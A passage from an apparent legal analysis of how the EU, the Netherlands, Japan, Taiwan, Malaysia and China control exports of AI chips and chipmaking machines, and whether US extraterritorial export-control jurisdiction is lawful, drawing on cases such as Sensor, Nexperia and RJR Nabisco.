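Regulation (EU) 2021/821, the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, requires an authorisation when an item listed in its Annex I leaves the customs territory of the Union. A listed server therefore needs an authorisation to go from Rotterdam to Shanghai, but normally not to go from Rotterdam to Munich, which is inside that territory.

The exporter is whoever holds the contract with the foreign buyer and has the power to send the goods out. That company applies for authorisation in the member state where it is established. A company with no establishment in the EU applies where the goods are, so a Californian supplier with accelerators in a Rotterdam warehouse needs a Dutch authorisation as well as anything BIS requires. Being established in the EU does not extend EU export law to goods that never enter the EU, so a Dutch company's Malaysian subsidiary that ships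 a server from Penang to Shenzhen makes no export under the regulation.

The regulation has no equivalent of the American reexport rule, de minimis test or direct product test. It does not cover an etching machine built in South Korea around a German laser and then sent to China. A national authority can make the buyer of the laser promise not to resell it without consent, but if a foreign buyer breaks the promise, the authority can do little except refuse the next licence.

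The EU's Annex I had no counterpart to 3A090 for several years after October 2022. The EU builds the annex mainly from lists agreed in multilateral groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia is a member and decisions need consensus. The European Commission added some advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment in an update that took effect in November 2025. Unlisted items need an authorisation only under catch-all clauses, for example when the authorities tell an exporter that the goods may be used in a weapons programme, or for military purposes in a country under an arms embargo. The EU's embargo on China rests on a political declaration from 1989, so lawyers can dispute whether it counts as an arms embargo under the regulation.

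Files are harder than goods to keep inside a customs border, so the EU definition of export includes sending software or technology abroad electronically, describing it over the telephone, and making it available online to people outside the EU. A Munich developer that lets colleagues in Shanghai download a file from a German server is exporting that file. The definition has no exclusion for encrypted files like the one in the EAR. But an export needs authorisation only if the file is on the EU control list or a catch-all clause applies, and at the end of 2025 the list had no entry for AI model weights as such.

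The regulation also applies to people who arrange deals or give technical help. A trader in Munich who arranges a sale of listed goods from Singapore to Shanghai is a broker, even though the goods never pass through Germany. He needs an authorisation only if the authorities have told him that the goods may be for one of the catch-all uses. If he knows of such a use, he has to report it and wait for a decision. A broker supplying an online retailer in Hangzhou would normally not need an authorisation.

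EU controls on technical assistance, which includes repairs, training and advice, cover help given from the EU, help that EU residents give while abroad, and help to foreign residents visiting the EU. Unlike the American rule for "U.S. persons", the EU rule depends on residence. It doesn't cover a French citizen who lives in Singapore and repairs a machine in Wuhan, but it does cover a Chinese citizen who lives in Eindhoven and flies to Wuhan for the same job.

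An operator in Frankfurt that rents chips to a Shanghai company sends no listed item out of the EU. Even if the rental counted as a technical service, the operator would need an authorisation only if the tenant were working on weapons or another use covered by the catch-all controls.

### Dutch and Japanese machines, and the American exemption

EU governments can add items to the common list on grounds such as public security, and the Netherlands did so for chipmaking machines. Since 1 September 2023, a Dutch ministerial regulation has required a licence to export the listed machines from the Netherlands to any destination outside the EU, without singling out China. For the lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML, the requirement depends on overlay, the accuracy with which a machine lines up one pattern on top of the previous one. The 2023 regulation covered immersion machines,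 which print through a film of water, with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. In September 2024 the government raised the limit to 2.40 nanometres, which extended the requirement to older models.

An exporter might try to ship a machine to China through Germany. Under the EU regulation, a member state may require an authorisation for the first leg if the exporter knows that the goods will leave the EU without further processing.

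Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act likewise requires permission for listed goods to leave Japan. In July 2023 the trade ministry added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to the list. Exporters can use bulk permits for 42 partner countries and regions but need individual permits for China. A Japanese machine shipped from Yokohama to Busan is a Japanese export. If the Korean buyer later resells it to a company in Shanghai, Japan has to rely mainly on any promise the buyer made at the time of purchase.

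BIS gives up part of its jurisdiction where an ally has a similar control. For example, from November 2023 ASML needed an American licence to send two of its older machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to advanced Chinese fabs, because the zero de minimis threshold applied to machines of their class unless the exporting country controlled them itself. When the Netherlands added the two models to its list in September 2024, ASML announced that it would apply to the Dutch government instead, although the machines, their American parts and their buyers had not changed.

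In September 2024, BIS created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls, which removes the American licence requirement for shipments of some quantum, chipmaking and other advanced items to partners with equivalent controls. The equipment rules of December 2024 extend the same principle by removing the requirement for shipments from Japan and the Netherlands to China.

### A deadline for allies

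From Washington's point of view, the main weakness of these exemptions is that an ally can require a licence and then grant it. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Senate bills would, among other things, compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers. Baumgartner (2026) offered a detailed House version that June in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, under a heading with the initials MATCH.

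Under his proposal, the Commerce and State Departments would have 90 days to identify "key chokepoint" machines and the Chinese factories that matter most. Diplomats would meanwhile press allied suppliers to impose controls on those machines for all of China and the other countries of concern, and to apply a presumption of denial to anything going to the listed factories. After 240 days, the departments would have to certify to Congress that every allied supplier had complied, or name those that had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days.

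Without that certificate, the Commerce Secretary would have to extend American jurisdiction to machines and other goods from the named countries. He could remove exemptions, restrict American components, or issue a new interpretation of General Prohibition 10, the rule behind the Ascend guidance. The definition of covered items includes a foreign product with any controlled American content above zero, and one containing a chip that was presumably made with American technology. This extends the December 2024 test for a machine with a $3 chip inside to almost any product that one of the listed factories might buy.

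Under present rules, the Dutch government decides whether an ASML machine may go to Shanghai, and BIS accepts its decision. Baumgartner's proposal would let it keep making that decision only if it started from a presumption of denial. The proposal would also require licences for servicing, so ASML could need permission to repair a machine it had lawfully delivered years before. If an ally complied, the departments could lift the American controls on its exports, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its policy.

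American toolmakers have reason to favour this, since they lose sales when a foreign competitor can get a licence that they can't. The proposal's countrywide controls exempt existing plants owned by companies from outside the countries of concern, such as a South Korean memory factory in China, and the whole section would expire after five years. But "allied supplier country" means any country outside the countries of concern that makes one of the key machines, so South Korea or Germany could face the same deadline as Japan.

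### Taiwan: controlling the factory's technology

Manufacture of the accelerator in the running example starts in Taiwan, which could in principle block its export. Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export "strategic high-tech commodities", and the government takes its list of dual-use items from the EU's. It also keeps a list of foreign entities for which exporters need special approval. In June 2025, eight months after news that a TSMC die had been found in Huawei's Ascend 910B, it added 601 names to that list, including Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry.

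Taiwan's export law does not cover the chips TSMC makes in Arizona, even though the process was developed in Taiwan, because the chips are not exported from Taiwan, which has no counterpart to the foreign direct product rule. The government instead regulates the investment and the know-how. In 2025 the legislature amended the Industrial Innovation Act to strengthen the government's power to approve or refuse large overseas investments. That year officials first described the policy as keeping overseas fabs at least one process generation behind those in Taiwan, and later as keeping them two behind.

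Under the stricter version, a foundry making 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan could run a 4-nanometre line in Arizona but would have to wait before moving its 3-nanometre process there. Taiwan's National Security Act separately protects "national core key technologies" against theft for foreign benefit, and these include chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below.

Taiwan has the most influence before an overseas fab opens, when it can refuse the investment or the transfer of know-how. Once the Arizona fab is running with Taiwanese know-how, no general Taiwanese rule requires permission for each chip. Under the American approach, BIS would keep jurisdiction over every wafer, but it would have to find out where each one goes.

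### Malaysia: chips that arrive, and chips that leave

According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to export American ones. The rule also covers transit and transshipment, where chips only pass through a Malaysian port.

Official accounts describe the covered goods as high-performance AI chips "of US origin", which most sensibly means chips of American design or chips that American law controls. Customs officers normally give a chip the origin of the country where a factory made or finished it, but that test would exclude the accelerator from the Taiwanese foundry and most of Nvidia's products, which is plainly not what the government meant. An exporter should assume that it needs a permit, though a defendant in a criminal case could rely on the ambiguity.

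The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, used different wording in November 2026, when he announced that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of graphics processors they import. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the duty will apply only to processors "subject to US export controls". This wording solves the problem of origin, but it makes the scope of a Malaysian law depend on American jurisdiction. It could even cover Huawei's Ascends, because BIS considers them likely to be subject to the EAR, though Johari's remark that other processors fall outside the duty suggests that he did not intend this.

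The disclosure duty is still a plan. According to The Jakarta Post, Johari said it would become law, and the Digital Ministry expects to bring a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027. Johari's ministry did not yet have details of the operators' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian investment bank MBSB, told the newspaper that confidentiality agreements bind most operators and colocation companies, which house and power machines that others own, may not know who uses them.

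Under the American remote access rule, a supplier must assume the worst if a data centre will not answer questions about its tenants. Confidentiality agreements often allow disclosures that the law requires, so a Malaysian statute could let operators answer. But the statute would have to require information about tenants as well as processors, and suppliers would have to be able to see it.

The Straits Times reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. It also reports that Nvidia makes its cloud partners limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. That cap is below the 50% line in BIS's reading of the 2023 headquarters test, but a partner can meet it and still exceed the 2026 threshold. A partner with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies under Nvidia's cap, but only 757 without an American licence.

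American authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies. The case showed how little Malaysian law applied to the use of chips inside the country. In *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), Johari considers the possibility that Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, bought processors for its own use in data centres and concludes, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". The permit rule applies at the border, and the chips might never have left Malaysia.

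Malaysia then moved closer to the American position without changing its statutes. Johari said on 18 November that data centres should comply with the new American rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that the Malaysian ministry had its investment agency tell data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies. That instruction is broader in one respect than the American listing, which restricts supplies of items subject to the EAR but does not by itself forbid a Malaysian landlord from leasing the companies empty space.

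The table follows one accelerator through these systems, leaving American law aside.

| Event | Permission needed outside the United States |
|---|---|
| The foundry ships it from Taiwan to a server maker in Eindhoven | Taiwanese, if the chip is on the list or the buyer is a listed entity |
| The server maker sends the finished server to an operator in Johor | Dutch, under the EU regulation, if the server is in Annex I |
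| The operator sells the server to another Malaysian company | Normally none |
| The operator sells it to a buyer in Singapore | Malaysian |
| The operator rents it to a Shanghai company's subsidiary | Normally none |

Under the EAR, the first four events are reexports or in-country transfers, and the fifth can require a licence if the tenant's share is large enough.

### China's 0.1% test

China's Export Control Law of 2020 also starts from the border, applying to controlled items that leave China and to those that Chinese citizens and organisations provide to foreigners. It covers reexports in general terms and makes foreign violators legally liable, but for four years the government had no detailed rule for goods made abroad.

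The Regulations on the Export Control of Dual-Use Items, in force since 1 December 2024, filled that gap. Under Article 49, the commerce ministry "may require" foreigners to follow Chinese rules when they send certain goods to particular foreign countries or buyers, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The goods can be foreign products that contain specified Chinese items, foreign products made with specified Chinese technology, or specified Chinese items themselves. These three categories correspond closely to the American de minimis, direct product and reexport rules. Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, says the Chinese reexport control applies only where an official announcement expressly provides for it.

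The ministry, MOFCOM, used the power on a large scale on 9 October 2025. Its *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), usually called Announcement 61, concerns seven rare earths. These metals are used in strong magnets and in sputtering targets, the plates from which chipmakers deposit thin films. Foreign companies would need a Chinese permit to send listed magnets, targets and parts containing the magnets from one foreign country to another if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the product's value.

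| | American de minimis rule | Announcement 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Usually 25%, 10% for Group E, zero for some machines | 0.1% |
| Content that counts | American parts that would need a licence for that destination | Listed rare earths originally produced in China |
| Foreign products covered | Any | Listed magnets, targets and parts |
| Destinations | Depends on the content | Anywhere outside China |

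Suppose a Japanese company sells a $2,000 motor module to a toolmaker in the Netherlands, and its magnets contain $3 worth of Chinese dysprosium. The dysprosium is 0.15% of the module's value, so the company would need a permit from Beijing. With $1 worth, the share would be 0.05% and no permit would be needed. An American part in the module would not count under the American rule if it needed no licence for the Netherlands, but the Chinese test has no such exception.

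Announcement 61 also had a direct product test, with no minimum percentage, for listed items made abroad with certain Chinese rare-earth technology. CSET's translation suggests that the item must also use Chinese rare earths, but White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* describes the test as covering rare earths "regardless of whether they originate in China". White & Case's reading makes more sense, because a test that also required Chinese rare earths would add much less to the content test.

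The list in Announcement 61 contains no processors. MOFCOM would decide case by case on applications to export magnets, targets and similar items for use in making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below or memory chips with at least 256 layers, in making the equipment and materials for those chips, or in AI research with potential military uses. It would in principle reject applications for military users.

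Beijing was therefore claiming authority over the foundry's supplies but not, in general, over the accelerator it makes. The accelerator's server was also unlikely to be covered, because at a price of $300,000 it would have to contain $300 worth of the listed Chinese metals, far more than the magnets in a few cooling fans hold.

The rules were more serious for machines. The list mentions only parts, components and modules, but the declaration that each seller had to pass to the next buyer refers to any item "that can be used independently" with more than 0.1% Chinese content, so a complete lithography machine might need a permit. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* cites an anonymous source familiar with ASML, who said the company was preparing for the effects and lobbying the Dutch and American governments for alternatives. ASML declined to comment.

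Jones Day's *China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* (2025) calls the announcement China's first use of extraterritorial controls on foreign-made rare earth items, and notes that it also extended restrictions on listed foreign companies to their affiliates. The 50% ownership threshold matched that of the American Affiliates Rule, which BIS had published nine days earlier. SMM's *The scope of rare earth items subject to this round of controls* (2025) reproduces a question-and-answer text in which MOFCOM called export controls on rare earths a common international practice.

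### The suspension now runs to January 2027

Announcement 61's reexport control on goods originally produced in China took effect immediately, on 9 October 2025. Its content and direct product tests for foreign goods were due to start on 1 December, but MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025) suspended the whole announcement on 7 November, along with five related ones, until 10 November 2026.

On 9 November 2026, the day before the suspension was due to expire, China's MOFCOM extended it until 10 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The report does not mention Announcement 61 by number, but it describes the measures as the October 2025 expansion of the rare-earth controls together with the controls on industrial diamonds and lithium batteries, which matches the package that MOFCOM suspended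 in 2025.

The suspended American Affiliates Rule is due to return on the same day, when the trade truce also ends. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China extended its suspension of a ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research institute, told Voice of America that China's general licensing requirements and its ban on exports to American military users remained in force. A manufacturer would be taking a risk if it planned its 2027 deliveries on the assumption that Announcement 61 would not apply.

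### Laws against obeying foreign laws

A government that objects to another country's laws applying to its companies can forbid them to comply. The EU's blocking statute, Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96, does this for a list of American laws, mainly sanctions on Cuba and Iran. An EU company may not comply with those laws unless the European Commission authorises it to, and it can sue for losses that their application causes. The EAR's chip rules are not on the list, so a Munich company that follows them by refusing to sell H200s to Shanghai does not breach the statute.

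The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in 2021 that the prohibition applies even if no American authority has ordered a company to comply with sanctions. The case was between Bank Melli Iran and Telekom Deutschland, which had cancelled the bank's telephone contracts after American sanctions returned in 2018. If the evidence suggests that a company cancelled a contract to comply with the sanctions, the company must show that it had another reason. But judges must also consider what the company would lose by keeping the contract, which mattered because the Deutsche Telekom group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

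China's rules have no fixed list of the foreign measures they cover. Paul Hastings' *China expands legal toolkit to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction* describes the 2021 version as covering measures that stop Chinese companies from dealing with companies in third countries. An American refusal to ship a chip from California to Shanghai would not obviously qualify, since it involves no third country. The remote access rule fits that description much better, because it can stop a Shanghai company from renting chips from a Japanese operator in Osaka.

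Chinese regulations issued in April 2026 go further. According to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026), officials must consider, among other things, whether the conduct has an "appropriate nexus" with the country claiming jurisdiction. The American connection is strong for an accelerator designed in California, weaker for a server that a Malaysian company owns and rents to a Chinese one, and weakest for an Ascend chip that has never left China. Beijing would have some trouble applying the test consistently, though, because its Announcement 61 claimed jurisdiction over a Japanese motor on the basis of $3 worth of metal. It could answer that China's Export Control Law allows reciprocal measures against countries that abuse export controls.

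Once Chinese officials have identified a foreign measure as improper, nobody may implement it or help to implement it. Companies that do may be put on a "Malicious Entity List", with penalties that include frozen assets and a ban on trade with China. An injured Chinese company can also sue them for compensation. If Beijing identified the remote access rule as improper, an Osaka operator that cut off its Shanghai tenant could lose a lawsuit in a Chinese court. These penalties and lawsuits would matter to a global cloud company with a Beijing subsidiary, but perhaps not to an operator with no business in China.

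China issued its first blocking order in May 2026, and it concerned oil refineries. China has so far responded to the US chip rules only with threats. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the day after BIS announced the remote access rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the US persisted.

### When two states claim the same chip

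Two states can often control the same item without conflict. If both require a licence, the company applies for both and ships once the slower authority has approved. A Dutch machine with Chinese magnets, on its way to Taiwan, could need permits from The Hague and, if Announcement 61 came into force, from Beijing. Conflict arises when one state requires what the other forbids. Under the translated dual-use regulations, a Chinese company must report any foreign government's request for an export-control inspection and may not agree to it without MOFCOM's consent. Fines run to 3 million yuan. A supplier with an American licence for H200s in Shanghai would be wise to have its customer seek that consent before the chips leave, rather than when American officials ask to see them.

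The Dutch chipmaker Nexperia makes ordinary chips, such as those that switch currents in cars. It has its headquarters in Nijmegen, makes many of its wafers in Hamburg, and sends a large share of them to Dongguan in southern China for packaging. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, has been on the American Entity List since December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the listing to Nexperia. The next day, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of the company's major decisions, citing fears that its management would move technology and production out of Europe. On 4 October, China barred Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished products.

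The United States relied on Nexperia's ownership, the Netherlands on its headquarters, and China on the place where workers finished its chips. The Chinese claim had the quickest effect because the finished chips were already in Dongguan. Nexperia asked the Chinese authorities for an exemption, while carmakers looked for other suppliers and some warned that production lines could stop. China exempted exports for civilian use in early November, as the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

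## Is this reach lawful, and who decides what a scope clause means?

The United States, the Netherlands and China acted against Nexperia on three different grounds, and no international court decided which was the strongest. International law has no general rule that gives one state sole authority over such a dispute. A state needs a recognised ground to regulate conduct abroad, and several states can have one at the same time.

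### The grounds a state can rely on

A state's power to make rules for people abroad, which lawyers call prescriptive jurisdiction, is separate from its power to enforce them there. BIS can declare a shipment from Penang to Shenzhen unlawful, but its agents can't seize the goods in Penang without Malaysia's consent. The *Lotus* case of 1927 arose after Turkey prosecuted a French officer whose steamer had sunk a Turkish ship on the high seas. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that states may regulate events abroad unless a rule of international law forbids it. Governments and scholars now more often expect the regulating state to show a genuine connection to what it regulates.

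Teter relies on the *Restatement* of foreign relations law, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, lists the usual connections between a state and the conduct it may regulate. A state may regulate what happens on its territory, what its own nationals do anywhere, and conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home. Under the "protective principle", it may also regulate foreigners abroad whose conduct threatens its security or a few other basic interests. The standard examples are espionage and counterfeiting the state's currency. The last two connections are harm to the state's nationals and crimes of universal concern, but neither fits a chip sale.

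| What BIS controls | Best ground | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| A chip leaving California | Territory | None |
| An American repairing a machine in Wuhan | Nationality | Chinese law applies to the same work |
| A US-made chip resold from Rotterdam to Shanghai | Condition of the original export | The reseller may never have accepted the condition |
| An accelerator from the Taiwanese foundry | Protection of the state | Most of its uses are civilian |
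| Any item for an Entity List company with a footnote | Protection of the state | Harmless goods count too |
| An Ascend chip running in Hangzhou | Protection of the state | Chinese firms designed it, made it and use it in China |

The effects ground gives BIS little legal support. Courts developed it largely for cases such as foreign cartels that raise prices for American buyers, where the harm follows directly from the cartel's agreement. If a Shanghai company trains a model in Osaka, any harm in the United States depends on what other people later decide to do with the model.

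Most of the foreign cases therefore depend on the protective principle. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the dangers BIS cites to justify the remote access rule: faster development of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and disruption of the global military balance. The first two are close to the accepted examples of what the principle covers. The third is much broader, because almost any useful machine sold to a rival affects the military balance a little.

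The table omits destination and headquarters because neither gives the United States authority over a foreign seller. Having a customer whose parent is in Shanghai does not bring a Dutch distributor under American law. BIS uses destination and headquarters to identify the sales it considers dangerous, which helps the protective argument by narrowing the claim.

### Can American origin be a ground by itself?

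The best argument for jurisdiction based on origin starts from Washington's power to stop the etching machine or the chip design from leaving the country. A state that may refuse an export may also allow it on conditions, and a foreign company that dislikes the conditions can buy its tools elsewhere. On this view, the foreign direct product rule is a condition of access to American technology, which a foundry accepts when it installs the machine.

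The reply is that a condition binds only people who accept it. A foundry that bought an etcher in 2015 accepted the rules of 2015, which did not restrict making an ordinary phone chip for Huawei. BIS added that restriction in 2020. A Malaysian operator that buys a finished server never dealt with the toolmaker. American law gives private owners less control of this kind. In a 2017 case about printer cartridges, the Supreme Court held that patent rights in a product end when the patent owner sells it, even abroad.

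Reciprocity is a harder problem for BIS. Advanced chips are made with Japanese chemicals and Dutch lithography machines that contain German mirrors. If countries had authority over every product made with their equipment or materials, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan could each forbid the sale of an Nvidia accelerator to a customer in Ohio, which the United States would hardly accept.

Origin therefore works better as a supporting reason for jurisdiction than as a ground of its own. It explains why the United States is the state able to act, but the security threat has to justify the action. On that basis, the claim to jurisdiction is fairly strong for a cluster of H100s and weak for a vacuum cleaner, although the same machine in the same fab might bring both under the EAR.

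State practice could eventually change this, since international custom develops from what governments do and accept as law. China now also has a direct product test, which makes it awkward for China to argue that there is no legal ground for one. But the EU has not adopted such a test, and the practice of two rival states is weak evidence of a general custom.

### The Siberian pipeline

In December 1981 Poland's communist government imposed martial law. President Reagan blamed Moscow and stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European manufacturers could still supply the pipeline, so in June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, and to foreign products made with American technology, including technology exported years earlier. The ban then covered,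 for example, the turbine rotors that Alsthom in France made under a licence from General Electric.

The European Communities, the forerunner of the EU, protested that August. They argued that goods and technology have no nationality, so the United States could not use them to claim authority over whoever held them abroad. On ownership, they relied on the 1970 *Barcelona Traction* judgment, in which the International Court of Justice tied a company's nationality to its place of incorporation and registered office. They also rejected the 1982 version of the argument from accepted conditions, that a private licence contract could give the US government public authority over the licensee.

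France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Texas company, to deliver its compressors, and Britain used a 1980 statute to forbid some British firms to comply with the American ban. The US government cut several European companies off from American oil and gas technology. Dresser asked a federal court in Washington to stop the penalties, but the judge refused emergency relief. Reagan lifted the ban in November 1982, so no American court reached a final decision on whether it was lawful.

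A Dutch court did examine the issue. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company whose ultimate parent was in Houston, had agreed to supply a French company, Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles, with 2,400 strings of geophones, sensors that detect ground vibrations in oil exploration. The buyer meant them for the Soviet Union, and Sensor said the American ban prevented delivery. On 17 September 1982 the district court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver.

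The court rejected three grounds for American jurisdiction. The nationality principle did not apply because Sensor was Dutch under a 1956 treaty between the Netherlands and the United States, which treated a company as belonging to the state under whose law it was organised. The protective principle did not apply because the ban served American foreign policy, which the court did not equate with the security of the state. The effects principle did not apply because a Dutch sale of geophones to the Soviet Union had no direct and unlawful effect inside the United States.

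*Sensor*, which lawyers often cite against the chip rules, concerned jurisdiction based on ownership. Europe's position on that point has largely prevailed under the EAR. BIS does not treat an American company's separately incorporated German subsidiary as a US person merely because of its parent. The foreign direct product rule still bases jurisdiction on American technology, a ground the Dutch judge did not have to rule on.

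The reasoning about security carries over more easily. BIS can argue that today's controls differ from those of 1982 because weapons design and cyberattacks threaten the United States more directly than a gas pipeline did. Its H200 policy makes that argument harder to defend, because BIS treats an H200 that reaches Shanghai through an American laboratory more favourably than one that comes straight from Taiwan. If the chip in Shanghai threatens the United States, its route shouldn't matter much. BIS could answer that the laboratory test and the volume limit keep the risk down, but the limit depends on American sales, which have no obvious connection to what the Chinese army could do with the chips.

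### Good faith, and the lack of a court

Teter accepts the versions of the foreign direct product rule that name sensitive items, including the one for advanced chips, but objects to the three Entity List versions in footnotes 1, 4 and 5, which have no general limit to sensitive products. Teter argues that these three "likely" violate international law, or soon will, because a security claim must be made in good faith.

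The standard comes partly from trade law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade bans most export restrictions but lets a government take action it considers necessary for its essential security. In 2019 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel, ruling on Russian limits on Ukrainian transit traffic, held that a government may not relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security interest. The panel still accepted Russia's defence, which suggests that the standard is easy to meet. Teter's summary omits this outcome.

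Teter offers two kinds of evidence of bad faith, one of which is poor targeting. Under the suspended Affiliates Rule, a company that is half British-owned and half owned by fifty listed firms, at 1% each, would count as restricted. A company in which one listed firm holds 49% and thousands of small shareholders hold the rest would not, though diversion is more likely there. This is a good criticism of the drafting, but any fixed percentage produces cases like these, and legislators use fixed percentages because sellers can check them.

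Washington also suspended the rule in return for Chinese concessions on rare earths, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the rule had no security purpose. Governments bargain over weapons too, and those still have a military purpose. Weapons makers also need rare earths, so access to them is partly a security interest. The suspension does show that officials thought they could do without the rule for a year.

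No court is likely to settle whether this reach is lawful. The United States withdrew its general consent to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice after Nicaragua sued it there in the 1980s. In December 2022 China requested WTO consultations on the chip rules the United States had issued that October, but Washington's position is that the WTO cannot review national security decisions. Even a ruling against the United States would have little effect, because it could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members because Washington has blocked appointments. Foreign governments' remaining options are to protest, retaliate or pass blocking laws.

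### What Congress authorised in 2018

Most of BIS's authority over chips comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the president restrict exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country of items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", whether the sender is American or foreign. He exercises this power mainly through the Commerce Department. A separate clause covers specified activities of US persons.

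Congress did not define which items are subject to US jurisdiction. Teter takes the phrase to mean that Congress did not change the existing limits of jurisdiction, so BIS cannot expand them by rewriting the EAR. BIS can reply that the foreign direct product rule was almost sixty years old when Congress voted, and that Congress kept the existing regulations in force. This reply supports the old, narrow rule better than it supports the versions BIS has written since 2020, which Congress had not seen. But Congress knew that BIS had been adjusting the rule for decades and did not stop it from doing so.

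Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, reads the Act's reach more broadly and finds its limits in Congress's statement of policy. There Congress declared that the government should use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only to the extent necessary. It also tied national security to American technological leadership, and that leadership to competitiveness in world markets. Cremean concludes that controls on AI hardware have limited benefits and that BIS should draft them narrowly. Teter cites another clause, under which unilateral controls should serve specific security and foreign policy interests. These criteria are reasonable for officials writing rules but weak in court, because they appear in a statement of policy and Congress gave companies no simple way to sue over them.

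### The presumption against extraterritoriality

American judges presume that a federal law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The Supreme Court restated the presumption in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), when it refused to apply American securities law to shares that foreigners had bought on a foreign exchange.

In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the US Supreme Court set out two steps for deciding a statute's reach. A judge first looks for a clear sign that the particular provision applies abroad. If there is none, the judge identifies the provision's "focus", meaning the conduct it regulates or the interests it protects, and checks whether the relevant conduct took place in the United States. *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), a trademark case, tightened the second step. A majority held that the relevant conduct must take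 place in the United States and that effects on American consumers are not enough.

The 2018 Act easily passes the first step because "reexport" and "in-country transfer" describe events that happen abroad, and Congress named foreign persons. Teter accepts that the presumption poses no problem here.

But the Court also held in *RJR Nabisco* that a statute with some foreign reach extends only as far as its terms provide. The Act's terms that apply abroad concern items, and its narrower clause on services concerns US persons. A Japanese company that rents out a chip is not a US person, so to regulate the rental, BIS has to connect it to an export, reexport or transfer of the chip itself.

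Teter also invokes the *Charming Betsy* canon, named after an 1804 Supreme Court case, under which judges avoid reading an ambiguous statute in a way that violates international law. Because the statute doesn't define "jurisdiction", the canon would let an American court consider the dispute about grounds. A judge would first have to find both that the statute is ambiguous and that the EAR breach international law, and BIS has a respectable argument from the *Restatement* that they don't.

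### Why judges have said so little

Companies usually challenge federal regulations under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside a rule that is arbitrary or exceeds an agency's powers. The 2018 Act exempts most export-control functions from that law, including its judicial review provisions and its general duty to take public comments before making a rule. BIS put the remote access rule into force before accepting comments on it.

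A company can still claim that BIS acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. To win, it must generally show that the agency violated "a specific prohibition in the statute that is clear and mandatory", under the test that Teter quotes. Offering a better reading of an unclear phrase is not enough. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football.

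The federal appeals court in Washington decided two such cases in 2022, and BIS won both. FedEx objected that BIS could hold it strictly liable for aiding illegal exports in parcels it had no practical way to check. According to Cremean, the trial judge held that the rule was rational and that a purely economic burden did not affect a fundamental right, and FedEx lost again on appeal. A cloud operator that objected to the cost of investigating its tenants would face the same reasoning with a weaker case, because the remote access rule, unlike the one FedEx challenged, requires knowledge.

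Cremean counts the FedEx suit as the only challenge to the Act's application, but overlooks *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo*. BIS had put a Chinese textile company on the Entity List over alleged forced labour, and the company argued that the Act did not allow listings for human rights abuses. The appeals court refused a preliminary injunction, relying partly on a clause that lets the Commerce Secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the Act. Teter calls this a poor reading because such a clause has hardly any limit, and suggests that a later court could confine the case to human rights. Neither case concerned BIS's authority over a foreign-made item.

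Most of the rulings Cremean collects on the wording of export controls come from criminal cases in which defendants argue, usually without success, that a term is too vague to support a conviction. In *United States v. Shih* (2023), a prosecution over semiconductor chips sent to China, an appeals court held that the control-list phrase "rated for operation" was clear enough.

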